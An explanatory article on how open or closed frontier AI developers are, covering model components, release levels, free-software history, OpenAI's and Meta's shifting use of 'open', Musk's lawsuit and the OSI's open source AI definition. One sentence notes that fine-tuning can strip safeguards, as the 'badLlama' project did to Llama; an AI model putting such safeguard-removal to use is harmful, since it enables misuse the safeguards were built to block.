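# Secrecy at frontier AI developers and the disputed meaning of "open" and "open source" AI

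## The parts of an AI system and the ways of releasing them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their products are built on foundation models, which are large models that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, from chatbots to programming tools. Most of these companies publish little about how they make their models, yet some have called a model, or the company itself, "open" or "open source". In ordinary software, those words have a fairly exact meaning that covers what users receive and what they may do with it. Critics call it openwashing when a company uses the words but holds back important parts or rights.

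Disputes over openness in AI concern which parts of a system a company releases and which it withholds. Some people want a fixed definition of open source AI. Supporters of downloadable models think releasing them spreads power, while others expect that even generous releases will leave power with the few companies that can afford to train large models. Still others want companies to keep frontier work secret because anyone could download and misuse what is released.

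### What goes into a model

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components that a developer could release. For a newcomer, the list can be shortened to a handful.

A language model's training data is mostly text, which the developer splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). During pre-training, the long first stage of training, a program has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the correct token more likely next time. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of data. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the text for that model came to more than 10 trillion tokens.

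Anyone with the training dataset can search it for hate speech, private information or a particular author's books, and can look in it for the source of a fault in the model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages central to training language models. Researchers could document the hate speech and low-quality text in it because it is public. White and colleagues say that developers withhold data more often than any other element.

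An AI system includes several kinds of code. Data-preparation code removes duplicates and filters out unwanted pages, so a recipient can use it to work out what the developer discarded. Training code defines the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations, and adjusts its weights. A recipient with the necessary hardware can use this code to train a model of the same design on other data. Inference code runs the finished model, and people who have it can fit the model into their own software or make it cheaper to run.

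The weights are the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, as they stand at the end of training. They determine how the model responds, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines without sending their data to anyone else. The developer cannot take back weights it has released. A recipient can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, imagine an engineer who fine-tunes a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in that style. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and the makers of "badLlama" used it to do this to a version of Meta's Llama. Researchers can study the numbers at work inside the model. If the developer also released checkpoints, which are weights saved at earlier points in training, researchers can follow how an ability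 developed.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones, so developers train it further using human feedback. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the comparisons are released, outsiders can see which answers people preferred, which partly explains the model's style and refusals. Anyone with the reward model can use it to train a different model on the same preferences. White and colleagues found that most developers release neither their pre-training data nor their feedback data.

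Documentation includes the model card, which describes a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and the data card, which gives similar information about a dataset. Readers learn what the developer believes about the model and get claims to check, but they often lack the means to check them. Even a test score can be hard to reproduce without the exact text of the questions, because spacing, punctuation and capital letters can noticeably change a model's results, as Basdevant and colleagues point out. A long document also may not cover every part of the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safety tests at length but describes the training data in one sentence: OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

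Compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, is the part that nobody can copy. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. A university that received every file behind such a model would have permission to repeat the training, but in practice could do so only with a large enough grant of computing time.

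The last part is the product. Customers rarely use a model on its own, because the company adds an interface, standing instructions, filters and monitoring, which can change what a user gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company released a single model in September 2026 in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The form for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. People who receive a product's code and settings can see which behaviour comes from the model and which from the company's additions. If they download only the weights, they get none of these additions and have to build their own.

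### From fully closed to fully open

A developer can combine these parts in many ways. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 and arranged their releases in six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. The public may not know that it exists, or may see only samples that the developer picked, as with Google's image generator Imagen.
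- Staged: the developer releases the system in steps and watches for misuse in between. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
- Hosted: people use the model through a website or app while it stays on the company's servers. Midjourney's image generator works this way.
- API access: customers' own programs send requests to the model through an interface (the API). The company can track and limit use, and may let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights.
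- Downloadable: people can take the weights away, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
- Fully open: everything is available, including the data.

Staged release fits awkwardly among the kinds of access because it mostly describes a timetable. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, for example, and people could eventually download the full model. A model is now called closed if people can use it only through a company's service, and open-weight if they can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds.

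Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice. A company can gate a hosted model or an API fairly well because it can revoke access. Gating a download makes access harder but is less effective, since an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague and the developer may never find out. Plans for gradual release can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

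Each step towards open release makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for the developer to control misuse. In Solaiman's sample, language models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) were generally released more openly, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

The gradient measures what people can obtain, not what they may legally do with it. Solaiman places BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers developed in public, at the fully open end. White and colleagues apply a standard from software and refuse to call BLOOM open at all, because its licence restricts how people may use it.

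### Free software and open source

In the 1950s, users of commercial computers had direct access to their software's code, and developers worked on it together, according to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). The free software movement arose in the 1980s in reaction to companies that withheld their code. Its founder, Richard Stallman, dates the campaign to 1983.

The free software movement judges a program by four freedoms, which the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* numbers from zero. Users must be free to run the program for any purpose (0), study and change it (1), pass on copies (2) and pass on their changed versions (3). Around 1990 the list had only three freedoms. The project later added the freedom to run the program and put it first as the most basic. "Free" refers to liberty, so a seller may charge for a copy.

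Freedoms 1 and 3 depend on source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it, in a language other programmers can read. A compiler usually turns this text into machine instructions, which a computer can run but people can barely understand. If a company ships only the instructions, its customers can use the program but can hardly alter it. The GNU Project defines source code as the "preferred form of the program for making changes in", and deliberately scrambled text does not count.

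The phrase "open source" came later, from people who wanted to win over businesses. The Open Source Initiative (2006) traces it to a meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would release its web browser's code. Christine Peterson suggested the term. Later that month Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which wrote the Open Source Definition and has published a list of approved licences since 1999. The founders argued for free software on "pragmatic grounds of reliability, cost, and strategic business risk" (Open Source Initiative, *OSI Launch*, 2007).

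The people involved disagree about why a new name was needed. Peterson, in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, says that newcomers heard "free" and thought of the price. Stallman, in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, says that talk of ethics made some people uneasy and that the leaders of open source chose to keep quiet about it. Both names cover nearly the same programs. Another of Stallman's points also applies to AI. He says that the natural meaning of "open source" is that one can look at the code, and that most people understand it this way, although the official definition demands much more.

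### Why weights are not source code

A file of weights holds rows of numbers that no programmer wrote and that a person cannot read as a program. It has no comments, and no line states a given fact or rule. A programmer who finds a mistake in ordinary software can usually correct the faulty line, but a developer whose model repeats a false claim generally has to change the training material and train again, or train further. Basdevant and colleagues observe that there likewise seems to be no simple way to remove a piece of data from a finished model without retraining if the data turns out to be fraudulent or its owner withdraws consent.

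In this comparison, the weights resemble the compiler's output, and the data and training code resemble the source code. Nobel and colleagues add that training loses information as it compresses the data, so nobody can reliably recover the dataset from the weights, just as nobody can work out a cake's exact ingredients and baking from the cake. They conclude that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used the weights of Llama 2 to build its much better successor, Llama 3.

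The comparison between weights and machine instructions is weak in one respect, because people routinely fine-tune weights, at far lower cost than training from scratch, whereas programmers seldom improve a program by editing its machine instructions. For many changes, a developer would prefer to start from the weights. For this reason, Basdevant and colleagues leave open whether the dataset or the model itself should be called the source. The OSI's 2024 definition of open source AI requires weights, code and information about the data.

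Developers often release weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are permissive licences (ones that allow almost any use) written for software, although White and colleagues regard weights as data. Most such licences do not mention a right to change and pass on model weights. White and colleagues worry that a developer could demand royalties once many people depended on a model, though they say this is legally untested.

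### Four releases compared

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a closed model. Fast Company Middle East reported that customers reach it through ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI encrypts the saved weights. Its public summary describes the training data by category and names one large public dataset, Common Crawl. The same description covers later releases in the model's lifecycle.

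Meta lets people download Llama 4 under certain conditions. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for a separate licence. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits certain uses and gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The OSAI Index, a European catalogue of AI releases, records only a general description of the model's training data, which begins with "a mix of publicly available" material.

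Young (2026) notes in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases weights on less restrictive terms. Open-weight releases lack much the same parts under either kind of licence. The Open Source Initiative lists the training code and the training dataset as missing. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), includes both.

| Model | Weights | Training data | Training code | What a recipient can do |
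|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Withheld | Described by category; one large dataset named | Withheld | Send requests through a service |
| Llama 4 (open-weight, restrictive licence) | Downloadable | Described in general terms | Withheld | Run and fine-tune it, within Meta's conditions |
| DeepSeek's models (open-weight, more permissive terms) | Downloadable | Withheld | Withheld | Run and fine-tune them, with fewer conditions |
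| Olmo (fully released) | Downloadable, with checkpoints | Released | Released | Run, fine-tune, inspect and, with enough compute, retrain it |

Llama 4 and DeepSeek's models differ mainly in the rights that come with them, while Olmo differs from both because its release includes more parts. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints to do this. The first Olmo models, released in February 2024, were fairly small, at one billion and seven billion parameters. Ai2 published more than 500 checkpoints and the training logs with them.

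## What OpenAI and Meta have meant by "open"

OpenAI has had "open" in its name since 2015, yet customers can use its best models only through a service. Meta called its Llama models open source from 2023. In 2026 it launched its Muse models as closed products, then released the weights of some of them.

OpenAI and Meta have used "open" in at least four senses. Open publication means publishing research, ideally in enough detail for other scientists to repeat it. Open access to a product lets anyone use the finished system through the company's service, while open weights let people download the model itself. In the loosest sense, "open" means that everyone should benefit from AI, whoever builds and controls it. A company can offer one of these without the others. For example, it might describe a model in full but keep the weights private, or release the weights but publish little about how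 it made them.

### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company co-chaired by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the founding post, quoted in Fortune (2015), OpenAI wrote that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work as "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. Fortune contrasted this with AI research at companies and at universities close to them, where scientists often shared papers but commercial interests guided the work.

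The post promised open publication for the benefit of all, but it encouraged researchers to publish rather than requiring them to, and it did not mention releasing trained models. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, from the same week, was similarly loose, committing the company only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

The founders went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, published on Medium on launch day. Altman said that all of the group's work would be available to everyone. Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", a remark that The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* reprinted. He did not explain whether people would hold the AI themselves or only use it.

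Three weeks later the founders privately discussed how open OpenAI should be. Musk had received a link to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that open release could help a reckless developer build dangerous AI first. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016 that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

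OpenAI's leaders were therefore using "open" in two senses within a month of the launch. In public they had used it to mean open publication, while in his email Sutskever treated publication as temporary and shared benefits as the lasting commitment. OpenAI did not make the email public until 2024.

In April 2018, OpenAI issued a charter committing it to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would benefit all of humanity. The charter also warned that, although OpenAI published most of its research at the time, it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This brought OpenAI's public position close to Sutskever's private one, although the charter did not redefine the "Open" in its name.

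### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first held back a major language model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages. The company published a paper and released a version with 124 million parameters, but it withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the risks. A group at Cornell University, for example, tested how credible readers found the model's text.

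In August 2019, before OpenAI had completed its staged release of GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. They collected web pages as OpenAI's paper described, adapted the public code of another language model, Grover, and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests they tried.

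When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding fits both the view that the delay was unnecessary and the view that it gave people time to prepare. By then, two people with modest funds had rebuilt the withheld model in six months, largely because OpenAI had explained how it worked. A developer that wants to prevent copying therefore has a reason to withhold the method as well as the weights.

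OpenAI had meanwhile changed its structure. In March 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave many details, including the model's 175 billion parameters, the arrangement of its layers, the computing used and the share of each dataset in the training mix. Filtered pages from Common Crawl made up 60% of the mix. OpenAI did not release the weights. Customers had to apply for access to an API, and many waited months.

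OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API: the income would pay for research, few people had the hardware to run so large a model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. In September 2020 it also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still send requests through the API, but only Microsoft gained rights to the underlying technology. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, wrote on Twitter that this seemed "the opposite of open". He was right about the weights, which OpenAI had not released, although it had published a fairly full paper on the model.

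OpenAI did release downloadable weights for some smaller models, including CLIP, which matches images with text, in 2021 and the speech recognition model Whisper in 2022. Its main language models stayed closed. ChatGPT, which opened to the public in November 2022 with a free version, gave far more people access to a product than any of the company's earlier work had.

The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, ended OpenAI's practice of describing its main models in detail. It contains many test results and a long discussion of risks. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving no further details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Readers therefore could not estimate what a similar model would cost to train, as they could with the details in the GPT-3 paper.

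Sutskever defended the change to The Verge that month, saying that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much and that in a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. He was describing a policy that OpenAI had followed and now regretted, which makes it harder to believe that the company's early openness was only for show.

OpenAI partly reversed course in 2025. In January, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a strong reasoning model, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though not all his colleagues agreed and it was not their highest priority. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 license. "OSS" usually stands for open source software, but OpenAI called the models "open-weight", which was accurate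 because it withheld the training data and training code.

OpenAI also disclosed more about these models than about GPT-4. It published their sizes (117 billion and 21 billion parameters) and reported that training the larger one took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. In October 2025 it added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a content policy written by the user. OpenAI's most capable models, up to GPT-6 Astra, have remained closed.

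### Musk's lawsuit

Openness was central to Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in early 2024. He alleged a "founding agreement" under which OpenAI would be a non-profit and would open-source its technology unless safety required otherwise. He argued that the company had no right to keep its technology secret for commercial reasons, and gave the undisclosed design of GPT-4 as his main example. He also called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). He had no single signed contract, so he based his claim of an agreement on emails, the certificate of incorporation and the founders' conduct.

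OpenAI replied by publishing emails, including Sutskever's, and wrote that Musk had understood that "the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Musk's "Yup" partly supports this, but he was agreeing to a short message that made several claims, and his one-word reply does not establish how much secrecy he had accepted or why.

Musk withdrew the case that summer and filed a new one in federal court. The new complaint focused on the $38 million he had given OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), and the dispute shifted towards money and corporate structure. OpenAI later argued in reply that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company and had registered one in September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new structure.

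By the trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's promise to share its technology was no longer central to the case. The jury considered whether OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Those claims concern limits on what people may do with a charity's assets, and an organization could meet or breach those limits whether or not it released its code and models.

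On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported, so they did not decide even those claims on their merits. The nine jurors were only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. The verdict therefore does not settle what, if anything, the founding promise obliged OpenAI to release.

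### Meta and the Llama licences

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial work, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights online. That July Meta released Llama 2, which it called open source. Anyone could download the model, and most businesses could use it for free.

Llama 2's licence was more restrictive than open-source licences usually are. It had the same limit of 700 million monthly users as Llama 4's, which affected few firms apart from Meta's largest rivals. It also barred anyone from using the model's output to improve a competing language model, and a separate policy banned a list of uses. The OSI objected within days that a licence which excludes some users and some purposes is not open source. Meta kept the user limit and the list of banned uses for Llama 3 in April 2024 and continued to call its models open source.

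Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the company's position in a July 2024 essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed rivals on servers, and argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also gave commercial reasons. Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's models the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. Selling access to models was not its business, so it could afford to give them away, and it would gain if other companies built tools around Llama. In February 2024 he had told investors that open source also helped Meta recruit.

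Meta published technical details as well as model weights in this period. The Llama 3.1 paper gave the size of the largest model (405 billion parameters), the amount of training text (15.6 trillion tokens), the computing power used and much of the method. OpenAI had refused to disclose any of this for GPT-4. Meta withheld the training dataset itself.

Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible. He repeated this reservation more prominently in July 2025, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) linked the warning to the risks Zuckerberg saw in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

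### The Muse models

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. It was Meta's first AI model in a year and the first from its new Superintelligence Labs. DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama* described the release as a turn away from Meta's open-weights strategy.

The closed period ended after four months, on 10 August, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a computer with a single graphics card. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from Muse, meaning that Meta trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed this choice in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), calling the licence "clean" and the old Llama licences "janky". The choice addresses the OSI's complaint about licence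 terms, but the OSI's 2024 definition of open source AI also requires code and information about training data.

Writers still disagreed on what to call the model. Hugging Face announced it as "open source", while Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) called it "open-weight". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was opening the model's weights and then called the model open source.

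On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions". He also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model. Axios reported that the release would come in the following weeks.

On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirmed that the model was Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two powerful Apple desktop computers could run it together. The released model differed slightly from the one Meta's own customers used. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports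 that Meta gave it extra safety training because it would run without the safeguards of Meta's own services.

Muse Spark Open is a substantial release. In Meta's own tests, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, which measures how well models do work tasks, against 31.1 for Inkling, an American open-weight rival. Chinese open-weight models did better on coding, and Kimi K3 led one test with 85 to Muse Spark Open's 76.4.

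The licence is less generous than Glimmer's. Meta described it as having "limited commercial terms", which Riley set out.

| Release | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 2 Community License | Companies with over 700 million monthly users must ask Meta; no using its answers to improve other language models; banned uses |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 3.1 Community License | Same user limit; answers may improve other models if these carry "Llama" in their names; "Built with Llama" label; banned uses |
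| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence text and copyright notices |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Model License | Separate agreement for companies that sell it as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in revenue over 12 months; "Built with Muse Spark Open" label; no military or critical infrastructure uses |

The Llama clause excluded a handful of giant companies. The new clause applies to much smaller ones, but only if they sell the model as a service. Developers who build the model into their own software pay nothing. The new clause fits a change in Meta's business since 2024, when Zuckerberg wrote that Meta did not sell access to models. Meta now has its own API, so a cloud company that hosts Muse Spark Open may be competing with it for customers.

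Meta also kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta has published no performance data for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement of Muse Spark Open, in which Meta explained the release by saying "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Kitson also notes that Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

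In this respect Meta has come to resemble OpenAI. Both now release the weights of some models and keep their best ones closed.

### The companies' defence and the charge of marketing

OpenAI's main defence is that "open" refers to who benefits from AI. In its 2024 reply to Musk, the company cited Iceland's use of GPT-4 to help preserve the Icelandic language and a Rhode Island healthcare provider's use of it to simplify surgical consent forms. This meaning predates the lawsuit. Sutskever wrote it down in January 2016, and the charter made shared benefit the company's goal two years later.

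This defence does not match what the founders had told the public. Altman had told Levy that everyone would be able to have the group's work, and a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2016 because of that interview would have expected open publication and probably open code. The defence also makes "open" mean very little, since most companies that sell something useful could claim to be open in this sense. Iceland and the healthcare provider are customers, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the model they use.

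Meta defended its wording on different grounds in October 2024, after the OSI published its definition of open source AI. A spokesperson told The Verge that there was no single definition and that older ones did not cover the complexity of current models. This argument has some merit, because weights are not source code and nobody can apply the old software definition to them line by line. But the OSI's first complaint was about excluded users and banned uses, and the software definition's rules on those apply to weights as easily as to a program. By 2026 Meta was using the more exact term "open-weight" in its announcement of Muse Spark Open.

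David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that large AI companies use the rhetoric of openness to influence policy and entrench their own position. Widder studies the ethics of technology, Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West helps to lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They published their analysis as a working paper in 2023 and in the journal Nature in 2024. If their argument holds for OpenAI, the company's name served partly as marketing, regardless of what it went on to share.

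The best evidence for reading OpenAI's history this way is the part of Sutskever's email that the company left out of the main text of its 2024 reply, where the quotation ends after "share the science". In the full email, which OpenAI also published, Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat reported. Sutskever, one of the founders, privately valued openness for the staff it would attract and expected the company to abandon it later.

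The email gives one man's view, and he was writing about hiring, not about winning over customers or regulators, so it does not prove that the founders were insincere. OpenAI also shared work of real value to its competitors for several years, including enough about GPT-2 for two graduates to copy it. A company that wanted only a reputation for openness could have shared much less. The documents better support the narrower charge that OpenAI's leaders regarded openness as useful and temporary from early 2016 and, at least until the 2018 charter, let the public believe it was more lasting.

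The charge fits Meta's use of "open source" more closely. Zuckerberg was frank about what Meta stood to gain. But from 2023 Meta applied a term already associated with particular rights for developers to a licence that withheld some of them, and it continued to do so after the OSI had pointed this out. The label can also bring legal benefits. Kitson notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open source models from some documentation duties, provided they pose no systemic risk.

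## The case for a fixed definition of open source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wants fixed conditions for "open source" because people act on the label without reading the licence. Programmers assume they may change software with that label and sell the result, and lawmakers have begun to attach lighter duties to it. Speaking in Amsterdam in 2025, the OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, rejected the idea that open source comes in degrees. The operating systems Linux and BSD have quite different licences, but both meet the same minimum conditions. His colleague Jordan Maris, who works on EU policy, warned that without a clear definition the term could become a marketing buzzword, according to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

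In early 2023, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) proposed to finish a definition of "open source AI" in 2025. The organisations it consulted feared that the term would have no clear meaning by then, or that EU regulators would define it themselves. According to the OSI's account of the process, its board therefore set a deadline of October 2024.

### Version 1.0, clause by clause

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. It restates the free software movement's four freedoms as the freedoms to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. These freedoms apply to the whole system and to each of its parts.

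Like the free software rules on source code, the definition also requires access to the "preferred form to make modifications". For machine learning, this form has three parts, and a release must include all of them:

- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data, including any that it cannot share, and explain where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.
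- Code: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data and the settings used in training. All of it needs an OSI-approved licence.
- Parameters: the weights and other settings, under terms that the OSI has approved. The definition mentions checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include.

The Open Source Initiative tightened the data clause of *The Open Source AI Definition* shortly before publication. The release candidate required "a detailed description" of the training data, and version 1.0 requires a "complete" one.

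The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the definition uses "licences" for code but "terms" for weights because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights. Whatever legal form the terms take, they must allow all four freedoms. A developer may require people who change the system to release their version under the same terms, a common condition in free software. The definition has no rules about safety, which the OSI regards as a separate discussion.

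A further clause covers weights released without the rest of the system. The developer may call them "open source weights" only if it also supplies the code and data information behind them, so an approved licence is not enough. Half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 survey by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that this does not mean the models meet the definition.

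Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on 13 systems in 2024. Pythia, Olmo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

Most of the volunteers, however, could not complete their reviews because they could not find the documents they needed. The OSI decided to keep approving licences, as it does for software, but not to certify AI systems. This is a problem for a definition meant to give people conditions they can check. Anyone can read a licence and see whether it bans certain users, but it is much harder to tell whether a developer's description of its training data is complete without seeing the data.

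### The quarrel over training data

A developer can meet the definition without publishing its training data, mainly because in some fields nobody could lawfully publish it. Patients may agree to let researchers train a diagnostic model on their records but not to put the records online, and a rule that required publishing the dataset would prevent any such model from being open source. Copyright can also prevent publication, since EU law lets developers train on many protected works but not distribute copies, and countries disagree about which works are in the public domain. Large datasets also contain some protected material by accident, and the OSI does not want a model to lose its open source status when someone finds that material.

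The OSI's answers to common questions divide training data into four classes:

| Class | Example | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Text whose licence lets anyone copy and share it | The data itself |
| Public | Web pages that anyone can read | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Photographs that an agency sells | Full details of where to get it, including for a fee |
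| Unshareable | Patient records | A description detailed enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure |

This guidance is stricter than the definition it explains. It requires developers to share open data, but the definition requires only a list of public data and where to obtain it. A developer could meet the definition with links that later stop working, a risk the OSI acknowledges.

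The OSI also denies that training data is a model's source code, since people who modify a finished model do not necessarily use the original data. It based this partly on a vote in early 2024. Four groups of volunteers each studied one system (BLOOM, Llama 2, Pythia or OpenCV, a software library for computer vision) and voted on which parts people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The combined votes rated the weights, architecture, training code and inference code "required", data-preparation code "likely required" and training datasets "maybe required". The OSI then set its cutoff just above the datasets, so its definition does not require them. It describes this cutoff as arbitrary and says that it wanted to test whether a definition without the data would still exclude models such as Llama, which the definition did.

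Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, thinks that training data is the source code and that the old definition could have covered AI. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) collects his objections and those of several other critics. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, announced that he would run for the OSI's board solely to get the new AI definition repealed. Amanda Brock, who heads the British non-profit OpenUK, said that most of the senior open source engineers she had spoken to shared her disagreement with the OSI.

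The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, accepts that a developer in the medical example can have good moral reasons to withhold patient records, and that doctors might be justified in using the resulting program. It would still not call the program free. This position is reasonable because it lets a hospital build and share a valuable model without changing what "free" means. But the OSI would lose something by accepting it, since it wants open source AI to exist in medicine, not just programs that fall short of the definition but that doctors are justified in using.

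Sam Johnston, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, complains that the four classes amount to accepting "any data, or none". He argues that people need the data to look for bias and to check that a developer did not train on proprietary material. Debian's guidelines were the basis for the Open Source Definition, and he predicts that Debian would reject software that meets only the new definition.

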